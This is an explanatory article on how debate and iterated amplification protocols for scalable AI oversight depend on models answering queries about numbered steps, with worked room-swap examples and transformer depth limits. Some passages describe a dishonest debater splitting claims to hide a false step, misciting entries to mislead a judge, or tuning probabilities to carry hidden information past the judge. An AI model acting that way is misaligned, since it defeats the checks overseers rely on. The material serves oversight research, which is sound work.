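# State tracking and positional indexing in recursive AI oversight

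## What a step query is and what a transformer needs to answer one

AI systems now produce work that is too long for the people responsible for it to check in full. Research on scalable oversight studies how to supervise such systems with limited human time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read the whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. Several schemes therefore divide the work into steps and have the overseer look at only a few of them. The overseer then relies on AI systems to report what happened at a given step, or which step went wrong. If those reports are unreliable, the check is unreliable too, however carefully the overseer examines the step.

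A step query is a question about a numbered step of a long computation or argument, such as "what is the state at step i?". Two families of oversight schemes depend on such questions. One is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters argue against each other in short statements, and a less capable judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and the choice seems to matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not improve that of weaker models. Debaters can narrow a dispute about a long computation to one step, but only by stating the computation's state at intermediate points.

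Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person and several copies of the model work out together. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the person splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to give the combined answer on its own. The person never has to read all of the material, because the splitting can continue until each subquestion depends on an isolated fact in it.

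### Three questions about one series of events

Five people, A to E, start in rooms 1 to 5 in alphabetical order. Eight events follow, and in each one the occupants of two rooms swap places. The state of a process at a given moment is everything about it needed to work out what happens next. Here the state is who is in which room, so it can be written as five letters in room order. A transcript is a step-by-step written record of a computation or argument. The transcript of this process is as follows.

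| Event | Rooms that swap | State afterwards (rooms 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | DCABE |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | DCEBA |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | DBECA |
| 6 | 1 and 3 | EBDCA |
| 7 | 4 and 5 | EBDAC |
| 8 | 2 and 5 | ECDAB |

Suppose a model has the whole table in its input and has to give the state after event 6. This is a recorded lookup, because the answer, EBDCA, is already in the table and the model only has to find it and copy it.

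If the right-hand column is removed and the starting order is kept, no line contains the answer to who is in room 3 after event 6. Event 6 moves the occupant of room 1 into room 3 without naming that person. Finding out who it was means going back to event 3, which moved the occupant of room 4 into room 1, and then checking that events 1 and 2 left room 4 alone. D started in room 4, so the answer is D. A query requires state computation when, as here, its answer appears nowhere and has to be worked out from the earlier steps. Only two of the six swaps moved D, but nothing identifies those two in advance.

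The type of event causes as much of the difficulty as the missing column does. If event 6 had read "D moves into room 3", a model could have searched for the latest line about room 3 and copied the name. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction for variables in a program, where an instruction may overwrite a value or exchange the values of two variables. In its tests, leading commercial models did well on the overwriting tasks but did no better than guessing on tasks with exchanges once the inputs grew long.

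In an error-location query, the column is restored with a mistake in it, and the model has to identify the wrong entry. For example, the state after event 5 might read DBEAC instead of DBECA. Applying event 5 to the previous state does not give DBEAC, and applying event 6 to DBEAC does not give the next entry. Both mismatches involve entry 5, so that entry is wrong. The answer is a number, whereas the answer to the other queries is a state or a person. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical form of this query, in which the prompt numbers the reasoning steps from 1 and the model has to return the number of the step with the first critical error, or 0 if it finds none.

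The word "first" is necessary because mistakes spread. If the transcript's writer had carried DBEAC forward and applied the remaining swaps correctly, the last four entries would be DBEAC, EBDAC, EBDCA and EADCB. All four differ from the true states, although only event 5 went wrong. A checker who independently knew only the contents of room 2 would notice nothing until event 8, when A appears there instead of C, because the room correctly holds B after events 5, 6 and 7. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same problem in written reasoning generally, where a procedure that verifies one block after another may pass the block that introduced a mistake and reject a later block where its consequences appear.

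### How a transformer produces an answer

The transformer is the standard neural network design for large language models. These models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. The system then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and runs the model again. Each run adds one token, so a long answer takes many runs. Tokens need not match the units that a question is about. For example, EBDCA might be one token or several, depending on the model's vocabulary.

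Inside the network, every token has its own list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists one layer after another. Within a layer, attention carries information from one token to another, and a further component then processes each token separately. For the token at position i, attention computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of w(i, j) · v(j)

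Here v(j) is a list of numbers that the layer derives from the token at position j, and the weights w(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. The layer sets each weight by comparing numbers from positions i and j, and a good match gets most of the weight. If the input labels each state with its event number, a question about event 6 can match the label "6", and the model can copy the state beside it. This is lookup by content, which means finding an item by what it says or by its label. Lookup by position means finding an item by its place in the order, such as the sixth entry in an unlabeled list.

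To look up a token by position, the model needs information about order. The weighted sum above does not supply it, because the result is the same however the earlier tokens are shuffled. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, solves this with a position encoding, a second list of numbers that depends on the token's position and that the network adds to the token's own list. Later models use other encodings for the same purpose. They all encode the position of a token, but step queries are about the position of an event. If every line of the table takes up a dozen tokens, the sixth event begins somewhere after the sixtieth token, and in a real transcript the lines vary in length. The model therefore has to work out an event's number from labels or by some form of counting.

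A forward pass is one run of the network over its input, producing one token. Within each layer, the network can process all the input tokens at the same time. According to *Attention Is All You Need*, an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations regardless of input length, while a recurrent layer needs more as the input grows because it works through the tokens in order. This parallelism means that a layer can use only what the layer below it has finished, so a result from layer 10 is available to layer 11 but not to layer 9. The pass ends after the last layer, and the number of layers is the same however many events the input contains.

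A transformer can follow more swaps than it has layers, because two swaps can be merged into a single rearrangement before the state they apply to is known. For instance, swapping rooms 1 and 2 and then rooms 2 and 3 always turns the order xyz into yzx. A layer can merge many neighbouring pairs at once, and the next layer can merge the results, but the number of swaps a network can follow is still limited. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to follow a series of rearrangements of five items within a single pass. Networks with two layers kept track of about 8 events, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. The answers went wrong beyond these limits, which stayed roughly the same when the input grew.

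Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. The model feeds each token back into its first layer, so the next pass can use a result from the last layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a transformer. They also calculate an upper bound on the number of elementary operations, each dependent on the one before, that can take place between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Most of these operations are ordinary arithmetic inside the layers, so the bound does not imply that the model can follow eleven thousand swaps. Doubling the length of a transcript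 doubles the number of swaps to follow but adds only 20 operations to the bound.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, especially in networks with few layers. Following a series of room swaps is also a matter of composing permutations.

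### Why a model may answer one query and fail another

Looking up a recorded entry takes very few dependent operations, and a longer transcript does not in principle add more, so depth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Locating the right entry is harder, particularly when the entries have no labels. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short lists of letters and words, without written reasoning. The 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 always gave the right number of items in a list, but it could not reliably fetch an item by its position. When asked for the n-th item of a 20-item list, it was correct 83.9% of the time counting from the start and 16.1% of the time counting from the end.

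State computation is instead limited by depth. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models a series of events that each rearranged five items and asked for the resulting state. Without visible reasoning, a model with 0.8 billion parameters answered 296 of 299 questions correctly when there was one event and 2 of 299 when there were two. A model with 27 billion parameters got 3 of 100 two-event questions right. It typically copied the latest event as if that were the new state, which works after one event from the standard starting order but fails after two. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right.

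Two events are well within what the small networks of He and colleagues managed in one pass, so the number of layers cannot fully explain these failures. Those networks trained on the task itself, with the correct state supplied at every position, while Lee's models had only instructions in the prompt. A depth limit establishes what a model cannot compute in a single pass, however much it is trained. It does not establish whether a given model has learned to use the depth it has, which is often the first question for someone designing an oversight scheme.

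Written reasoning removes the depth limit but requires the model to generate more text. On documents with 1,000 room swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the complete final state correctly in all five of Lee's trials, with a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens, or about 28 per swap. The model must also read its own text correctly. For example, it must read back the state it wrote after event 5 before applying event 6, so a long state computation contains many recorded lookups of this kind.

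Finding an error in a complete transcript takes less serial depth than it may seem, because each check compares one state with its neighbour and does not depend on the other checks. A single pass can therefore, in principle, perform all the checks in parallel. He and colleagues argue that a one-pass checker can grade a transcript only if each step follows directly from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. If the transcript leaves a gap that takes serial work to bridge, the checker has to redo that work. A model that detects a wrong state must still convert its place in the text into a step number, and it can get that number wrong. This conversion reverses the usual lookup by position. Zhang and colleagues also tested this direction by asking models for the position of a given item, and performance was again worse when the count ran backwards from the end.

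Real transcripts often fall between the complete table and the bare list of swaps. Suppose the record shows only the states after events 4 and 8. To give the state after event 6, a model has to find the state after event 4, DCEBA, apply the swap of rooms 2 and 4 to get DBECA, and then apply the swap of rooms 1 and 3 to get EBDCA. This is a recorded lookup followed by a state computation over two events, and two events were already too many for both models Lee tested without visible reasoning.

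## The step queries made by debate protocols

A debate protocol specifies what each debater must state, in what order, and how the judge decides. In the four protocols below, debater A defends an answer and debater B disputes it. The answer comes from a computation of T steps, which may be a program or a plain-language plan whose steps call for human judgment.

| Protocol | What A must give | What B must give | What the judge checks |
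|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection debate | The state at about log T steps | About log T choices between two halves | One step |
| Full transcript | All T entries of a transcript | The number of a wrong entry and of the entries it depends on | One step |
| Stochastic debate | A probability for each of T steps | A decision at each step whether to object | One probability |
| Prover-estimator debate | A way to split the claim in each round, then single bits of a proof | Probabilities for the parts | A few bits of the proof |

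Logarithms here are base 2, so log T is the number of times T steps must be halved to reach one, which is about 10 for a thousand steps and 20 for a million. A quantity that is O(T) grows at most in proportion to T.

### Bisection debate

Halving a computation to check it is a classical technique in complexity theory, and the 2018 debate proposal applied it to AI oversight. Irving and colleagues observed that long arguments are usually long because they have many branches, whereas a debate follows only one. An argument that is long because each step depends on the previous one can take the same form if one debater states where the first half ends and the other chooses which half to examine.

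Their example is counting the primes below a large number x. The obvious method is to go through the numbers in order and keep a running total. In the debate, A states the total at x and at x/2. If the total at x is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and B names that half. A then states the total at the midpoint of that half, and so on until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from this test, the judge only adds and subtracts. Forty rounds are enough for a trillion numbers. The same method works for simulating a deterministic process whose state is short enough to write down.

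Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later developed bisection debate, a version in which the honest debater's work stays close to the work of running the computation once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

1. A claims that the computation leads from a given start state to a given end state in t steps.
2. A gives the state after t/2 steps.
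3. B names the half that is false.
4. The debate returns to the first step with that half, so that t is now half as large.
5. When only one step is left, the judge carries it out and compares the result with A's claim.

If A skips event 6 of the eight room swaps from the previous section but applies the others, it will claim that the final state is DCEAB, when it is actually ECDAB.

| Round | Events in dispute | A's midpoint state | True state | B names |
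|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | after event 4: DCEBA | DCEBA | second half |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | after event 6: DBECA | EBDCA | first half |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | after event 5: DBECA | DBECA | second half |

Only event 6 is left. The judge takes DBECA, swaps rooms 1 and 3, and gets EBDCA. A claimed that the state was still DBECA, so A loses. The judge has checked one swap and does not need to know what happened in the other seven.

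A had to give the state after events 4, 6 and 5, in that order. B's choices determine which steps come up, so A must be able to give the state at any step.

B can run the computation once, keep the record, and compare each of A's states with it. If A's midpoint state is right, the second half must be false, because it starts from a true state and ends in a false one. If the midpoint state is wrong, the first half is false for the same reason. B therefore needs the state at the same steps as A. Each of these queries is a recorded lookup if the record is in B's input, and a state computation if it is not.

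B's choices also give the location of the error. If 0 stands for the first half and 1 for the second, B answered 1, 0, 1, which is 5 in binary. The first five events are in order, and the sixth is wrong. B never had to produce the number 6, because a program that runs the debate can keep track of the interval and calculate its midpoint.

A can move the false step but cannot remove it. Suppose A works backwards from DCEAB and gives ECDBA as the state after event 4. Events 5 to 8 lead from ECDBA to DCEAB, so the second half is correct. But events 1 to 4 do not lead from ABCDE to ECDBA, so B names the first half and the debate narrows to a false step there.

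Anyone implementing the protocol from the paper should check which half the debate continues with, because the published rules seem to have the two branches reversed. If B sends a 1, meaning the first half is false, the debate continues with the second half. If B sends a 0, meaning the second half is false, it continues with the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept these rules in the 2024 conference version. In the accompanying proof, B indicates the incorrect half and the debate ends at an incorrect step, so the debate has to continue with the half that B named. Under the printed rules, B's first choice in the example would send the debate to events 1 to 4, which A carried out correctly, and A would win. Debaters trained under those rules could learn to send the opposite bit, but a model that follows the written instructions would lose debates it should win.

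An honest A needs to run the computation only once. In the proof, B uses a more laborious strategy than the one above, rerunning both halves in every round. B still carries out fewer than 2T steps in total, because each round covers half as many steps as the one before. Each simulated step can take O(log T) time because the machine has to keep track of its position, so each debater's total time is O(T log T).

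The judge's running time depends on S, the space needed to write down a state. The judge checks that each of the roughly log T states is well formed, which for the room swaps means that every letter appears exactly once, and then checks one step. This takes O(S log T) time and a fixed number of human judgments. For five rooms this is very little work. But if the state is an entire software project, A has to restate the project in every round and the judge has to look through it each time.

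### The full transcript and cross-examination

A second protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes the dependence on S through cross-examination, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater that cannot see the rest of the debate. The judge may also read only selected parts of the transcript. With language models, a designer can run several copies of the same model, or query one model after deleting the earlier messages from its context. A copy asked in isolation for the state after event 6 cannot adapt its answer to the half that B has just attacked, so a false account is harder to keep consistent.

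The protocol has three moves. A writes out the transcript of the whole computation. B gives a location t where A has made a mistake, along with the coordinates I(t) of the earlier entries that step t depends on. The judge reads those entries and checks whether entry t follows from them.

B has to give I(t) because each entry holds only a small part of the state. In the formal model, entry t is the single bit that the machine writes at step t, and the rest of the state is in earlier entries. A comparable record of the room swaps would list only what each event changed, so entry 6 would read "E to room 1, D to room 3". To check it, the judge needs to know who was in those two rooms beforehand. Event 3 was the last to change room 1 and event 4 was the last to change room 3, so I(6) consists of entries 3 and 4. A complete objection to entry 6 contains three step numbers (6, 3 and 4), and B has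 to get all of them right.

A dishonest debater B could also misuse these numbers. Suppose debater A's entry 6 is correct, but B names entry 2 instead of entry 4. Event 2 put person A in room 3, so entry 6 now seems to move the wrong person into room 1. The published protocol does not separately check that B has named the right entries. A designer could add this check by letting debater A point to a later entry for the same room.

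B must also give the exact location t of a mistake, because later entries inherit it. Suppose A writes out complete states again and skips event 6, and B objects to entry 7, which is false only because of that skip. The judge swaps rooms 4 and 5 in A's previous entry, DBECA, and gets DBEAC. This matches A's entry 7, so the judge rules for A. When a transcript contains several independent mistakes, B needs to locate only one of them.

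Each debater again needs O(T log T) time. The judge needs O(l log T) time and a fixed number of human judgments, where l is the length of a question put to a human. The log T factor arises because a step number has about log T binary digits. The protocol also covers cases in which A devises the solution itself. A then submits a plan and a justification, and the transcript records the checking process.

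In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits a judge can read and still decide correctly. They describe a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and the two input values, which comes to log(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. For a million gates that is 23 bits, 20 of which encode B's answer to an error-location query.

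The same move can shorten the judge's own work. When a debate would normally require the judge to carry out a long evaluation, A can write it out and B can point to a mistake in it. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, where n is the length of the input. As an illustration, the paper gives about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That number is the logarithm of a million, but the actual bound depends on the length of the evaluation. If the evaluation takes n² gates, the bound is 43. A judge cannot do much better, because an answer that depends on every input bit requires reading at least log n bits. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most 3.

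In one variant without gate numbers, the debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's two inputs until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge can look up. Each move takes one bit, but the number of moves grows with the depth of the circuit. A circuit for a sequential computation is about as deep as the computation is long, so naming a gate by its number takes far fewer bits in that case.

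These figures count only what the judge reads. The debaters in this analysis have unlimited computing power, so an honest B always finds a wrong gate and gives its number correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries suffice when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Steps that involve chance

Bisection fails when the steps are random, because two honest runs of the same computation can pass through different states, so there is no single midpoint state for A to report. Human judgment causes the same problem, since different people may answer the same question differently. In a third protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have A report probabilities. The debate goes through the computation in order, one bit per round.

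1. A gives the probability that the bit at step t is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no larger than A's probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B can object, which ends the debate at this step.

Drawing the number this way prevents either debater from steering the bit, because the number is uniformly random as long as one of the two contributions is. If B objects, the judge estimates the probability at step t from repeated samples, for example by asking many people. B wins if A's probability differs from this estimate by more than a set margin. If B never objects, the final bit decides the debate.

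One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which A has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. A might estimate a 3/4 probability that a person would see such a flaw in a particular study. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

At each of the T steps, A has to find the relevant earlier bits and answer a query, and B has to form its own estimate. B never has to name a step, because it objects in the same round as the disputed step. The protocol therefore avoids the error-location query of the full-transcript protocol, but it takes T rounds.

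The time and number of human judgments required depend on K, which measures how strongly small changes in individual judgments can shift the final outcome. Each debater needs O(K² T log T) time, and the judge needs O(K²) human judgments, however long the computation is. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which can be raised by repeating the debate and taking a majority vote.

The constants behind these expressions are very large. With K = 1, the published protocol allows A's probability to be off by at most 1/600, and the judge draws about 20 million samples to settle one objection. A computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The independence from T therefore describes how the amount of work grows, and a practical scheme would have to allow a much larger error in A's probability.

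Any margin gives A some freedom in its answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can adjust its probabilities slightly to carry information about something unrelated, without reducing its chance of winning. Each round carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, they add a check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

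### Prover-estimator debate

The full-transcript and stochastic protocols require A to show every step of the argument. If A may instead summarize parts of it and expand them only on request, A can split a claim so that B knows one part is false but cannot work out which. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), B only estimates how likely each part is to be true and does not have to find the false one.

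For a transcript of T steps, the natural way to split a claim is again to halve it. The claim that steps 1 to 8 are all correct becomes one claim about steps 1 to 4 and another about steps 5 to 8. After log T rounds, the remaining claim concerns a single step.

1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into parts.
3. B gives probabilities for the parts.
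4. A chooses the part with which the debate continues.

A earns a reward for correctly predicting whether B's probability for the claim is too high or too low given B's probabilities for its parts. The rewards grow each round, so an honest A can make up for early losses. In the last round, human judgment replaces B's probabilities.

The step query occurs in that last round. The remaining claim refers to certain positions in A's supposed proof, and the judge has to see the bits at those positions. To get each bit, the protocol runs A with no other debate context and asks for the bit at that position. The main theorem assumes that an honest A can return bit j of the proof given only the original question and the position j.

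No other protocol includes such a bare question about a position. For the room swaps, a fresh copy would receive the starting order, the list of events and a question such as who is in room 3 after event 6, to which it would have to answer D. The preceding states are not in its input, so the query is a state computation, and in a long proof the copy may have to reconstruct everything up to position j. A designer could instead store a proof that A wrote before the debate and give it to the copy, which would make the query a recorded lookup. But A would then have to write out the whole proof, which splitting claims was partly meant to avoid.

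The copies must also use the same proof. In the theory, A is a fixed function, so bits 40 and 41 always come from the same proof. A language model that samples its output may produce a slightly different proof each time it runs. Two copies could then return inconsistent bits even though both proofs are valid.

A debate uses human judgment only once, at the end. B does most of the computation, since it needs probabilities that A cannot distinguish from the truth. If A splits claims into q parts over d rounds, one debate takes O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²) calls to models like A, where n is the length of the input and η is the advantage that a dishonest A may keep. q has to stay small because the number of calls grows exponentially with it.

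Step-by-step computations do badly under this protocol. An honest A can count on an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how much a claim depends on individual parts. For a transcript, ρ is 2 because the whole is correct only if both halves are. With d = log T rounds, the reward is therefore 1/(2T), which is 1/16 for eight events and about 1/2,000 for a thousand. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to T. The protocol does better on arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence when no single piece decides the outcome.

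The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error was in the stability condition, which limits how much small changes in the probabilities of the parts may affect the whole claim. The original definition used conditional probabilities (the probability of one part given the answers to others), while the corrected one uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each part by itself). Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. A design that relies on the guarantee in the earlier version should be checked against the new definition.

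In October 2026, these three and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). After A splits a claim, B can either show that the claim depends too heavily on individual parts, in which case A loses, or pick a part at random and continue with it. The probability of picking each part is based on how the claim depends on its parts. Suppose A says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when most do not. A paper drawn at random from those A lists as supporting it will then expose a false statement at least a quarter of the time.

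This means B does not have to find the error. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against a dishonest A holds only on average. For a chain of steps, however, choosing at random works much less well than knowing where the mistake is. In the room-swap debate, a B that picked halves at random would reach event 6 once in eight attempts, while a B that can compare states would reach it every time. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of repetitions, about ρ^d, is close to the minimum for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box.

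### What the theory assumes about the debaters

The guarantees for the first three protocols apply to an honest debater that can run the entire computation and predict human judgments along the way. In the conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume only that the debaters can simulate those judgments, not that they will report them truthfully. They concede that even this may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to a different premise, that the two models are equally capable and one is truthful, and proposes proofs by a single model instead.

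The formal model also assumes that a machine goes to exactly the position it needs, with the only overhead being the O(log T) time per step for keeping track of positions. The analysis does not account for a debater that means entry 6 but writes 7. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues relate the model to language models by treating the transcript as the string of tokens that the model outputs. If this is read literally, B would have to report that, say, token 4,183 is wrong and list the positions of the tokens it depends on. This requires lookup by position in a long, unlabeled sequence, and models already failed at such lookup in the experiments on short lists in the previous section. Numbering the steps would make the task easier, but B would still have to give the right number.

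An honest debater in either role can lose through such a slip. Suppose A correctly claims the final state ECDAB but gives the state after event 4 as DCEAB, with the last two letters swapped. B challenges the first half, and A must then defend a state that no sequence of correct steps produces. The judge sees only the last disputed step and cannot tell whether A lied or misread a line.

A mistake by B matters most after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debates to continue when the system is in use, but without human judges. The user accepts A's answer unless B points out a flaw, so if B misses a false step, the user accepts the wrong answer and nobody checks the transcript.

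## The step queries made by iterated amplification

Unlike debate, iterated amplification has no opponent who can challenge a wrong answer about a step. The model trains on answers that earlier copies of it helped to produce, so a mistake about one step can pass directly into the training data. In some tasks the subquestions are step queries, and the model must eventually answer the original question without any subquestions.

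### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues describe a person, H, who splits questions into subquestions for a model, X. H asks copies of X up to a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and sees each answer before asking the next. X then trains on H's combined answer, and the improved X helps H in later rounds. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, H uses X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

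X needs far more examples than a person could work through, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the answers. H′ learns from records of H working on a sample of questions, and works with copies of X to produce X's training examples. H′ has to keep learning throughout, because the answers it receives change as X improves.

Each question goes through only one level of splitting. The copies of X answer their subquestions directly, using what X learned earlier from splitting easier questions. After training, X works alone and has to answer directly what a full decomposition would answer through dozens of smaller questions.

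X need not follow the decomposition internally. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its parts independently. However, when X gives an answer, an overseer cannot inspect the steps H would have taken. The overseer can still ask X the subquestions and check whether the answers are consistent, since X was also trained on questions of that kind.

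### The five tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the person. In each task, X receives a collection of facts, called a context, and answers questions about it. Two of the tasks use graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges.

| Task | Question for X | What H can look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation? | Where one application sends x | 7,000 |
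| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | The definition of x, or one value of the function f | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | A random neighbour of x, whether two points are connected, or the label of x if it has one | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour of x, or whether an edge leads from x to y | 24,000 |
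| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all inputs that match a pattern? | One value of f | 10,000 |

A permutation σ rearranges a set of N elements, and σ^k(x) is where x ends up after k applications of σ. For example, if people in N rooms repeat the same reshuffle k times, the person who started in room x ends up in room σ^k(x). That room is the state at step k. The context lists only the effect of one application, and k runs from 2 to 63, so answering every question requires computing the state.

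H splits the question by halving k:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Take this permutation of eight elements, the smallest size in the experiments.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

To find σ^13(1), H asks X for σ^6(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ^6(5) and gets 6. Because 13 is odd, H then looks up σ(6), which gives the answer, 8. Following element 1 through the table one application at a time gives the same result: 1, 4, 7, 2, 6, 8, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2, 6, 8.

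Splitting σ^13 all the way down takes as many lookups as going step by step. Each σ^6 becomes two applications of σ^3, and each σ^3 takes three lookups, so with the final σ the total is 13. The saving comes from X, which can learn to give σ^6 of any element directly. H then needs two answers from X and one lookup.

The experiments used binary for k, so H could halve it by deleting the last digit. For example, 13 (1101) becomes 6 (110), then 3 (11). A deleted 1 means one more application of σ. H′ could therefore learn the arithmetic on step numbers as a copying rule, which probably helps explain why 7,000 calls to H were enough. Decimal step numbers would make decomposition harder.

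In sequential assignments, the context is a small program with up to 64 variables, together with a table for a function f that turns two numbers from 1 to 8 into a third. In the largest programs, eight variables have a fixed number as their value. Each of the others is defined as f of two earlier variables, for example:

- p := 3
- q := 5
- r := f(p, q)
- s := f(r, p)

Suppose that f(3, 5) = 2 and f(2, 3) = 7. To find s, H looks up its definition, asks X for the values of r and p, receives 2 and 3, and looks up f(2, 3), which is 7. The program's state is the set of values assigned so far, and the answer to the question is one of them. Finding p is a recorded lookup because its value is in the context. Finding s is a state computation, as it is for 56 of the 64 variables in a full-size program. But the chain of definitions behind a variable is usually much shorter than 64 steps, because each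 definition refers to two earlier variables picked at random.

Of the other tasks, shortest path comes closest to a step query. H asks X for the first point on the way from x to y, then for the distance from that point to y. Wildcard search only adds up values, and their order does not matter.

### What the experiments found

Training began with contexts of size 8 and went up to size 64. The size increased whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. These answers came from H′ and copies of X, so X could reach the threshold even if some of them were wrong.

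X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the true answers. Generating the training data roughly doubled the computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Amplification therefore took less of H's time, but X still trained on a very large number of examples, which H′ and copies of X supplied.

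For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy by recursion depth. They grouped the values of k into five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63), each needing one more level of splitting than the last. H can square or cube a permutation without help, so combined answers in the lowest range quickly became almost perfect. Once X learned to imitate them, correct combined answers became possible in the next range, and so on up to 32–63.

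X was always somewhat less accurate than the combined answers it imitated. The combined answers in each range were slightly less accurate than X's answers in the range below, because each combined answer depends on several correct answers from X. Accuracy also dropped each time the contexts grew, then recovered.

### Answering in one go

X was a small transformer. Six layers processed the context, and three more used the result to turn a question about it into a single vector. A small network then generated the answer from that vector. X could not write out any reasoning before answering.

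Nine layers are enough, in principle, for any k below 64. A layer can combine two known powers of σ, so the first layer can work out σ² for every element and the second can add σ³ and σ⁴. By the sixth layer, the network can have computed the powers 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 48. Every k below 64 is the sum of at most one number from each of the groups 1–2–3, 4–8–12 and 16–32–48. For example, 45 is 1 + 12 + 32. The three answering layers can each apply one of these powers. X therefore had enough layers for the task, though it may have learned a different method.

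The permutations can differ. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers that composes k permutations from the input, alternating them with k fixed permutations that the model has to learn. For k = 64, that is seven layers.

Learning this is harder than representing it. Wang and colleagues analyze a broad class of learning methods as a stand-in for gradient descent. If all the training examples have full length, these methods need either examples or computation that grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter compositions makes the growth polynomial, whether the examples are ordered by difficulty or mixed together. The exponential bound relies on permutations that the learner has to infer, so it does not apply directly to permutation powering, which has none. Amplification includes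 easier examples anyway, because X also trains on the questions that H needs as subquestions.

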